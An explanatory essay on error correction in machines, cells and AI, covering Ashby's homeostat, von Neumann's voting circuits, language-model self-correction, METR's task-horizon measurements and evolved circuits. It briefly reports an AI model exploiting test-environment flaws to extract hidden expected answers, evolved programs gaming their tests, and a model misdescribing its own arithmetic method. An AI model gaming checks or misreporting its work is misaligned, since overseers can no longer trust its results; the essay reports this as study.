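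The homeostat has two feedback loops. A fast one moves the magnets, and a slow one changes the fast one when it fails. Ashby called this *ultrastability* and compared it to natural selection, because unstable arrangements eliminate themselves and leave the stable ones. An ultrastable autopilot could safely be connected to the ailerons at random. Ashby estimated that a designer would have to specify only about six things to make an ultrastable system of 1,000 variables stable, whereas an ordinary one would need at least 1,000 correct adjustments. Ultrastability didn't require special hardware, and when Alan Turing heard of Ashby's plan, he suggested simulating the machine on a computer instead of building it.

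### Why the parts must settle separately

Ashby openly acknowledged the homeostat's weaknesses. It either succeeds or fails completely, whereas a puppy learning to walk gets steadier day by day. When it adapts to a second environment, it usually loses its adaptation to the first. Its worst weakness is the time it needs to adapt.

Suppose any new arrangement has a one in ten chance of suiting a given environment, and the machine takes one second on average to find one that does. The chance that an arrangement suits N environments at once is one in 10ᴺ, so the average search takes 10ᴺ⁻¹ seconds, which is 100 seconds for three environments and 3.2 billion centuries for 20.

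Adding units causes the same problem. A homeostat with 100 units would have 25¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁴⁰. That wouldn't matter if a good share of them were stable, but Ashby tested small systems with randomly chosen connections, and his results suggested that stability becomes rare as systems grow. He concluded that a homeostat of 100 units would have practically no chance of adapting.

The search becomes manageable if each part can keep a good setting once it finds one. Suppose 20 parts each have a one in ten chance of finding a good setting on each trial. If all 20 must succeed on the same trial, the search takes 10²⁰ trials on average. If each part stops when it succeeds while the others continue, it takes about 35.

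Ashby found an example of separate learning in the sea anemone. An experimenter fed one side of an anemone's mouth pieces of meat alternating with pieces of filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side took only the meat. The tentacles on the other side still accepted both and had to learn the difference separately.

But parts that never affect one another can't work together. A learner driver may swerve when changing gear, while a skilled driver can steer and change gear independently and still combine the two when necessary. Ashby therefore wanted parts that were independent much of the time but could still interact. Ashby (1956), in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, recorded what he regarded as a proof that learning parts must be separate in this way.

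### How many responses a regulator needs

A machine can correct a disturbance only if it can make a suitable response. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, turned this into the *law of requisite variety*, where variety means the number of different possibilities. Suppose sunshine warms a room by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees above the target, and a cooler can lower the temperature by certain fixed amounts. The table shows how many degrees above the target the room remains after the cooler's best response.

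| Warming by the sun | Cooler can remove only 0 | Cooler can remove 0 or 2 | Cooler can remove 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Number of different results** | **4** | **2** | **1** |

In this example, the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different results. Whenever that is so,

number of results ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

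With four disturbances and two responses, even the best choice of responses leaves two different results. A thermostat is consistent with the law even though it can only switch the heating on or off, because it acts repeatedly, and ten on-or-off decisions in a row make 1,024 possible sequences.

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the minimum variety a regulator needs, but not how to find the right response. The homeostat got its variety from random settings and used the 45-degree limit to select among them. It had a finite number of settings, so there would always be some disturbances it could not correct, as there are for any animal.

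### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Ashby's magnets and switches could find a new arrangement only if they themselves worked. The mathematician John von Neumann asked what happens when every part of a machine sometimes fails, including the parts that do the correcting. He gave his answer in lectures in 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952).

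The basic method is to build three copies of a circuit, give them the same input, and send their outputs to a *majority organ*, a component that passes on whichever answer at least two of them give. Let η be the chance that a copy gives a wrong answer, and ε the chance that the majority organ itself malfunctions. If the errors are independent, at least two copies are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The chance of a wrong final answer is then

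η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose each copy is wrong 10% of the time and the majority organ malfunctions 1% of the time. Two or more of the three copies are wrong in 2.8% of cases, and the majority organ's malfunctions raise the error rate to about 3.7%. If three such voting circuits feed another majority organ, the rate falls to 1.4%, and after another round to 1.06%. With further rounds it settles at about 1.03%, because the last majority organ still malfunctions 1% of the time.

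Voting works only if ε is below one in six. Above that, each round adds more errors than it removes, and the output becomes closer to random. This resembles Eigen's error threshold. The one-in-six limit applies to the most favourable case. In a full network, some majority organs have to do the computing, and their inputs will often disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. Von Neumann's construction for such networks requires ε to be below 0.73%. It also roughly triples the number of components for each additional step in the longest chain, so a chain of 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion, which he called impractical.

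Von Neumann's second method replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle are active, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are, it means "no". Anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and combines their signals to bring a nearly unanimous bundle closer to unanimity. The method works for component error rates below 1.07%. Von Neumann calculated that at a rate of 0.5%, an operation fails about 3% of the time with 1,000 wires per bundle, but only about twice in ten billion operations with 10,000.

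He applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, it must perform about 14 trillion actions without a failure, which requires bundles of about 14,000 wires. The machine would then need at least 35 million tubes. Making the bundles 25% larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable.

Von Neumann hoped to explain how brains manage with unreliable cells, but he was disappointed. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls that von Neumann had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

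Both methods use agreement in place of a known correct answer. This protects against independent faults but not against a mistake in the design, since three copies of a badly designed circuit will all give the same wrong answer.

Memory has to be protected too. Gács (1986) studied reliable computation in *cellular automata*, grids of simple cells that each change according to the state of their neighbours. Information stored anywhere in such a system decays, so the cells have to keep restoring it.

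### Patterns that regrow

A newer kind of cellular automaton can regrow a picture after someone erases part of it. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues gave each cell 16 numbers, four of which set its colour and transparency. At every step, a small neural network, identical in every cell, updates the cell's numbers based on their current values and those of its eight neighbours. A single cell can grow into a picture of a lizard this way, though no cell has access to the whole picture.

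The team found the rule by gradient descent, a method that adjusts a network in small steps to bring its output closer to a target. When a network had learned only to grow the lizard, the picture often fell apart or spread afterwards. To make regrowth reliable, the team also erased parts of the picture during training.

Later work gives mixed evidence on whether such training is necessary. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) replaced the neural network with logic gates and trained them to produce a checkerboard. The finished circuit, which used 22 active gates, kept the pattern intact when the researchers permanently disabled a large portion of the cells, and in a second test it repaired the pattern, although nobody had designed it to do either. But a checkerboard repeats, so each cell needs much less information about its position than it would in a lizard. *Texture Regenerating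 and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) had to change the training procedure to make damaged textures regrow well, and regrowth still became less reliable as the damaged area grew.

*Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) used a similar method to locate damage in three-dimensional shapes. The researchers damaged known shapes and trained each cell to detect whether a neighbour was damaged and, if so, in which of six directions. They then started with a small cluster, added cells in the directions the existing cells indicated, and repeated this until no cell detected damage. The cells could locate the damage but, unlike the cells around a wound, did not produce the replacement cells themselves.

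*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) examined such an automaton during repair. Damage increased activity in a broad region around it. In every pattern tested, recovery was associated with more redundancy, meaning that several of a cell's numbers carried the same information. It was also associated with less information that only a combination of those numbers could reveal. Von Neumann's circuits depend on redundancy, but this result doesn't establish that redundancy causes the automaton's repair.

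### Who decides what counts as an error?

In each of these machines, a person decided what counted as an error. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit, and Mordvintsev's team chose the lizard. Even Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a machine's goal as the final state "interpreted as the purpose", which seems to leave the purpose partly up to the interpreter.

The objection is right about the standard. Ashby pointed out that, with badly placed limits, an ultrastable system may pursue the wrong goal or do nothing when it is in danger, but he added that living things have the same weakness. He described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother had several times smelled burning and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. People do not choose to feel pain or choose their normal level of blood sugar.

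The objection is wrong if it means that the designer also supplied the correction. When Ashby tied two magnets together, he didn't know which settings would work, and he hadn't planned for the fibre. Ashby (1956) argued that a machine can end up with more design than its designer put into it, because its environment supplies information too. Premise 3 of the weak argument is that people can program only what they understand. If "program" includes setting up a search, the homeostat is a counterexample, and so are neural cellular automata, because training found their rules. Von Neumann's circuits are not a counterexample, because he specified every step. The premise still holds to the extent that the makers had to be able to recognise failure.

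Organisms and machines get their standards from different sources, and failing to meet them has different consequences. Animals whose blood sugar settles at a harmful level tend to leave fewer descendants, so selection can change the level. When the homeostat fails, its switches keep turning. Some later researchers built robots that regulate their own battery charge or temperature. These standards are closer to survival, but people still chose them. A fixed standard also limits what a search can find. The homeostat could only find another way to keep four magnets near the centre, whereas Lenski's bacteria gained a new source of food.

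## Can current AI systems find and correct their own mistakes?

When the homeostat failed, it switched to another random setting, because the failure didn't indicate which setting would be better. Neural networks learn from errors that do indicate this. People can therefore train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, whereas Ashby thought a homeostat of only 100 units would have practically no chance of adapting.

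### Training as feedback

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, and training adjusts them. To train a language model, a program feeds it text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The program then measures the error, usually as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next. The error is 2.3 if that probability was 10%, and 0.69 if it was 50%.

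*Gradient descent* changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, with larger changes to the weights that affect the error more. *Backpropagation* calculates how much each weight affects the error, working back from the output layer by layer. A network with two weights is enough to show one step, where the error is half the squared difference between the output and the target.

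1. The network multiplies its input, 1, by a first weight of 0.5, and then multiplies the result by a second weight of 2. The output is 1. The right answer is 2, so the gap is 1.
2. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by half as much, because that weight multiplies 0.5. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by twice as much, because the second weight doubles it.
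3. Each weight changes by the gap times its influence times a small fixed number, here 0.1. The second weight rises by 0.05 to 2.05, and the first by 0.2 to 0.7.
4. The new output is 0.7 × 2.05, or 1.435. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.565.

Training a language model is negative feedback repeated over enormous amounts of text. People supply the text, the measure of error and the rule for changing the weights, but not the weights. The error is a matter of degree, so slightly better weights count as progress, whereas in the homeostat every arrangement beyond its limit counted as an equal failure.

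### Rewarding answers that a program can check

A model trained only to predict text tends to reproduce what people write, including their mistakes. Developers therefore add *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good results instead of for matching an example. It is easiest to apply when a program can check the result, as with a maths problem that has a known answer or code that must pass tests.

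Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts this average from each score. It then makes the word choices in the two right attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and those in the six wrong attempts less likely, with a strength of 0.25. If all eight attempts fail, it changes nothing. Because the model varies its attempts at random and the checker selects among them, training can strengthen a way of solving problems that nobody demonstrated.

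Developers use this method to train *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared such models with ordinary ones from the same seven families. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of the others'. The training may have strengthened an existing tendency. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' working and found that even models without training in long reasoning often repaired them. But *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, longer self-correction can go with lower accuracy.

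### Learning after training ends

Once developers release a model, its weights usually stop changing. The model can still respond to an error message or a user's complaint, because that text becomes part of the input from which it predicts the next word. This feedback doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts without it unless a program has saved notes for the model to read.

Some researchers have built models that keep learning. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and then train on them. It later answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model took in more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, a weakness the homeostat also had. *Learning to Discover at Test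 Time* (2026), by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, avoids this problem by having a narrower goal. It continues reinforcement learning on a single hard problem to find one excellent solution, so it doesn't matter much what the model forgets.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

Early attempts to have models correct themselves during a task went badly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models to answer questions, review their answers and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's score on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89%. GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, because it often replaced a right answer with a plausible wrong one.

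Earlier studies reported gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. This meant that only wrong answers could change. With that help, GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%.

Voting worked better than reviewing. In the same study, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the maths problems with a single answer and 82.5% when the researchers took the most common of three answers. If its errors had been independent, voting would have raised the score to at least 86%, according to von Neumann's formula for three copies of a circuit. The model must have repeated its mistakes on some problems, much as a design fault affects every copy of a circuit.

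Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without outside feedback. In one set of logic puzzles, the models had to label variables true or false so that every condition in a list held. They also answered multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the models reviewed their work.

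| Model | Puzzles, first answer | Puzzles, after review | Expert questions, first answer | Expert questions, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview for puzzles, 2.5 for questions) | 97.0 | 100 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

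The puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check, because a model can go through the conditions one at a time. No model changed more than 2.1% of its puzzle answers from right to wrong. The expert questions cannot be checked this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers to them but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, which was 27% of the answers it had initially got right.

Stav and colleagues also asked two language models to rate how easily answers could be checked in different parts of a reasoning test. Review helped more in the parts rated easier to check. In Codenames, a word-association game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse.

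Models seem to find it harder to notice a mistake than to fix one. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning better when someone told them where the error was. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models without special training in reasoning by putting identical errors either in their own output or in text from someone else. The models often corrected the error in the other person's text but missed it in their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models could often fix a mistake once prompted to look for it.

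### Checks from outside

A *coding agent* is a language model that can also run programs and edit files. It can write code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Mathematicians can give a model a similar check with a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The checker rejects even convincing errors, so the model can fail many times as long as one attempt passes. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that models improve more slowly, and by less, when they correct themselves without such outside help.

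These checks detect only the errors they were built to detect. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a proof checker doesn't verify that a theorem is the one people meant to prove. Models may also learn to pass the test without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

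### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the system catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

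Without correction, a 1% chance of error at each step reduces the chance of success to one half after about 69 steps. Eigen's formula also gave about 69 for one mistake per 100 letters and a twofold advantage, because both numbers are ln(2) divided by the error rate.

The calculation assumes that checking never spoils a correct step. When 99 steps in 100 are right, a check that fixes nine errors in ten does more harm than good if it spoils more than one correct step in 110. So the more reliable a system is, the lower its rate of false alarms must be for checking to help. A review that spoils 27% of right answers, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did on the expert questions, would make a long task almost impossible.

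### How long a task can models complete?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how success declines as tasks get longer. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

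Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the time horizons in METR's data file on 6 October 2026. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the longest horizons, about 17.4 hours at a 50% success rate and 3.1 hours at 80%. For the six recent models on the list, the 50% horizon was roughly four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon.

If a model had a constant error rate of 1% per step, its success rate would fall to 80% after 22 steps and to 50% after 69, a ratio of about three. The measured gap is wider, probably because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have the same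 result all six times. Many failures therefore seem to happen because the model cannot do the task, not because it made a random slip, and checking its work again would not help much with those failures.

The horizons themselves are rough. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks behind these figures. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement, because the same curve determines both. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β. According to METR (2026), the 50% horizon is h and

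80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Better results on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The October data file gives about 49 minutes, after METR expanded its task set and corrected a curve-fitting mistake. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's curve ignores differences in difficulty. METR says it cannot estimate a 99% horizon without about 300 very different tasks at each length, far more than it has. So nobody has a good measurement of horizons at the reliability that long unsupervised work would need.

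METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from company data that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Part of the difference from METR's figures may come from how people estimate task length, since METR's testers are new to the task while a company's researchers know their own code.

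METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still improving exponentially at some tasks but remained weaker at those that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

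### How this compares with error correction in cells

Models and cells both gain accuracy by checking more than once, which uses more time and energy. Voting among several of a model's answers resembles kinetic proofreading in cells, but repetition helps models less because they often repeat the same errors.

Reviewing an answer is more like mismatch repair, in which *E. coli* uses chemical tags to identify which strand is wrong. A model that compares its first answer with its second has no such tags, so a disagreement doesn't show which answer is right. A program test or a proof checker can show this, as the tags do in the cell. But most of what people ask of a model has no original to compare the answer with, as DNA copying always does.

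A model can fix an error in one conversation and repeat it in the next, because correcting a mistake within a task doesn't change the model's weights. Similarly, DNA repair leaves an established harmful mutation in place. Removing the model's tendency to make the error takes more training, usually on examples and tests that people have chosen.

Cells and language models also differ in what happens after a failure. A cell uses its proteins to repair the DNA that encodes them, so if repair fails badly enough, the cell dies and its faulty repair genes are lost with it. A language model doesn't maintain the computers it runs on, and a wrong answer leaves its weights unchanged until people retrain or replace the model.

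## Must designers understand a process in order to program it?

People who retrain a language model to remove a mistake usually don't know which weights caused it. They supply examples and a test, and gradient descent changes the weights. This seems to contradict premise 3 of the weak argument, that people can program only what they understand. The premise long predates neural networks, and a version of it appears in the first published discussion of what a general-purpose computer could do.

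### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that it could not come up with anything of its own but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

In Lovelace's view, the programmer had to know the steps but not the result, though people often take her to mean that a computer can produce only what its programmer already knows. She pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided someone knew which operations to carry out. She even imagined people inventing mathematical series arbitrarily and letting the engine calculate results they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, but she doubted this would be much use.

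In his reply to what he called Lady Lovelace's objection, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines she knew, which didn't rule out machines that learn. He also considered a variant, that a machine can never surprise us, and answered that machines often surprised him. He argued that people who think otherwise assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to predict its next output from the earlier ones.

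Turing's fuller reply was a plan for a machine whose abilities nobody would have to program directly. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day without mistakes, might program an adult mind in fifty years. He proposed a quicker method, which was to write a simple program for a "child machine" and then teach it. The first child machine was unlikely to be right, so experimenters would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this series of trials to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

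Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little about what went on inside it. His experimenters therefore need to understand the child machine's program and recognise good learning, but they don't need to understand the adult mind that results.

### Deutsch's missing idea

The weak argument draws most on David Deutsch, who thinks this kind of plan cannot work for AGI. He argued this in the essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form.

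1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical process, so AGI must be possible.
2. What distinguishes people from apes and from existing programs is the ability to create new explanations.
3. People create explanations by conjecture and criticism, as Popper held.
4. Nobody knows how to program this.
5. What is missing is a philosophical idea, and neither computer science nor the study of the brain will supply it.

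Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that even copying somebody else takes conjecture. A person who watches someone cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for, or the copy will fail if the wood is a different shape. Deutsch says that statistical methods that adjust the probabilities of existing guesses don't help, because they never produce a new one.

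Deutsch's main argument for step 4 starts from the fact that programmers normally begin by specifying what counts as a correct output. If they wanted a program to explain dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity affects galaxies, they could list the acceptable explanations only if they had already made the discovery themselves.

This doesn't follow, because a test doesn't have to contain the answer. A program could generate explanations and check them against astronomical data, just as a proof checker can accept a proof that nobody has seen before. But almost all random explanations fail, so a search needs some way to tell which ones are closer to a right explanation, and nobody has a good general measure of that.

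Deutsch has a further objection that a better measure wouldn't resolve. He holds that a thinker's objectives are themselves guesses, which change as the thinker learns. He says every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has focused them more narrowly on moves likely to win. An AGI could decide to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent another game. Deutsch concludes that the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped".

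He nevertheless thinks there may be little left to discover. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he argues that the information needed must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and that a single idea may be enough. But if explanation depends on four abilities and chimpanzees already have three, the genetic difference would still be small, even though a programmer would have to supply all four.

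Evolution produced human thinkers without understanding anything, so it seems to be a counterexample to the premise. Deutsch considers repeating this by letting ape-like programs evolve in a virtual world. In "Creative Blocks" he objected that an automatic judge of thinking would itself have to be able to think. But natural evolution selected only for survival, which required no thinking judge. In the later essay he objects on moral grounds that the experiment, if it succeeded, would cause vast suffering along the way. That is a reason not to try it, but in giving it he concedes that people might create an AGI without first understanding how one works.

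In a 2012 reply to Deutsch's "Creative Blocks", the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave more ordinary reasons for the lack of progress toward AGI. He argued that computers were too weak, that AGI received little funding compared with narrower projects, and that combining many complicated components into one working system was hard. The lack of progress alone couldn't show whether Deutsch or Goertzel was right. Since then, computing power and funding have grown enormously and AI systems have become far more capable, which is roughly what Goertzel's explanation would lead one to expect.

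Deutsch doesn't count this as progress towards AGI. *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, includes the point that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". In September 2025, though, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a future language model would change his mind if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said it would.

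### Knowing the rule without knowing the result

"Understanding a process" can mean knowing its rule, knowing what it will produce, or knowing why it keeps producing new things. Someone who writes a program that copies strings, changes a few letters and deletes the worst copies knows its rule completely, but may have no idea which strings will be left after a thousand rounds or whether anything interesting will appear after that.

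Premise 3 is plausible if it means that designers must understand a process's rules, at least when they have to write those rules in code. It is false if it means that they must understand how the product works, since farmers had already bred better wheat without any theory of heredity. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) compares most evolution in software to animal breeding, with an automatic score in place of the breeder's choice.

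### A circuit nobody designed

One of the clearest cases is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in 1996. He used a chip made of small cells. A computer can change the cells' functions and connections by writing bits to the chip's memory. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

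This would have been easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided none. The circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, and a signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to measure. Many people thought it couldn't be done.

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which specified a circuit.
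2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output.
3. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.
4. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 by combining and mutating strings from the current one, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be parents. Each new string had 2.7 mutations on average.

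The best of the first 50 circuits gave 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one did little more than copy the input to the output. The last faults disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many of their outputs constant as he could without affecting the circuit's behaviour. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held their outputs constant, and in one case much worse. He suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

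Later tests explained part of this. The unconnected cells lie beside the paths of important signals and probably alter their timing. But the circuit can also measure how long a single pulse lasted, almost as soon as the pulse ends, although nobody could detect any activity in it during the pulse. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked, and the core of the timing mechanism remained unexplained.

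Thompson's program produced a circuit whose workings he didn't understand. He knew exactly how the program altered and selected circuits, and the only other thing he needed to understand was how to score them. Earlier experiments failed when the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a 0. The successful score gave credit for slight improvements, but he still had to adjust it so that circuits that simply copied the input would score zero.

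### When the test means something else

Designers often misjudge their own tests. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories in which evolution in software surprised the people running it. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but he got tall, rigid creatures that reached a high speed by falling over. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs to faulty software, had to fix a program that sorted lists of numbers. The test checked only that the output was in order, so a version that always returned an empty list passed. In another experiment, the test compared each program's output with files of correct answers. One evolved program deleted the files, and the test then gave it and all its competitors perfect scores.

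Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he had every new mutant tested in isolation and removed if it was faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When he made the inputs random, the surviving programs did the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so many still passed. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

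Some surprises arose even when the test was sound. Antoine Cully's team evolved gaits for a simulated six-legged robot to prepare for broken legs. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot couldn't walk if no foot ever touched it. The search found a gait in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection shows that such surprises happen but not how often. The stories refute the idea that programs can only produce what their makers have in mind. They also support a more modest version of Deutsch's complaint, because in each failure a person had to notice that the winning solution was useless and change the test.

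### Networks that people train but cannot read

Trained neural networks are now the most important example of products that their makers don't understand. Gradient descent can be described on a page, but it produces billions of weights without any explanation of what each one does. Researchers have to work that out afterwards, much as biologists do with the parts of a cell.

Researchers have had some success in working out how trained networks do their tasks. In 2023 a team worked out how a small network added numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. During training, the network had developed a method based on sines and cosines that nobody had programmed. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit,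 and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. The researchers said their technique gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it explained only part of how the model reached a particular answer, which is far from explaining the whole model.

People may need such explanations to trust a model or repair it reliably, but they didn't need them to build it.

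### What the premise gets right

Defenders of the weak argument can give up the claim about products and still have a serious point. Living things have kept producing new forms for billions of years. If nobody knows what makes that possible, nobody knows how to write a program that does the same, even though everyone in the field can write one that uses variation and selection.

Thompson ran his experiment for about another thousand generations after the last faults had gone, and the best circuit's behaviour didn't visibly change. The program kept mutating and selecting circuits, but none could do noticeably better on the test, and nothing rewarded a circuit for doing anything else. Lenski's bacteria also lived under fixed conditions, but those that evolved to eat citrate released compounds that other bacteria could feed on, which changed what selection favoured.

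In this form, premise 3 is that people can't deliberately program unending novelty until they know which conditions produce it. Without that knowledge, someone might still find the right conditions by luck or by trying many, as Turing proposed to do with child machines. Turing's experimenter could judge each machine by how well it learned, but no finite trial can confirm that a program's novelty is unending, because a program that has produced new forms for a month may stop the next day. A theory of the conditions would therefore be more useful here than one would have been to Thompson, who could see on an oscilloscope when he had succeeded.

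### Evolution as a form of learning

Theorists who treat evolution as a kind of learning have taken two approaches to studying what it can learn. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant published the more mathematical one, a theory of "evolvability", in 2009. He describes an organism as a function that turns conditions, such as which chemicals are present, into responses. Each environment has an ideal function, and an organism's fitness depends on how often its responses match the ideal. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection favours those that match more often. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal without the population size or the number of generations growing exponentially with the number of conditions.

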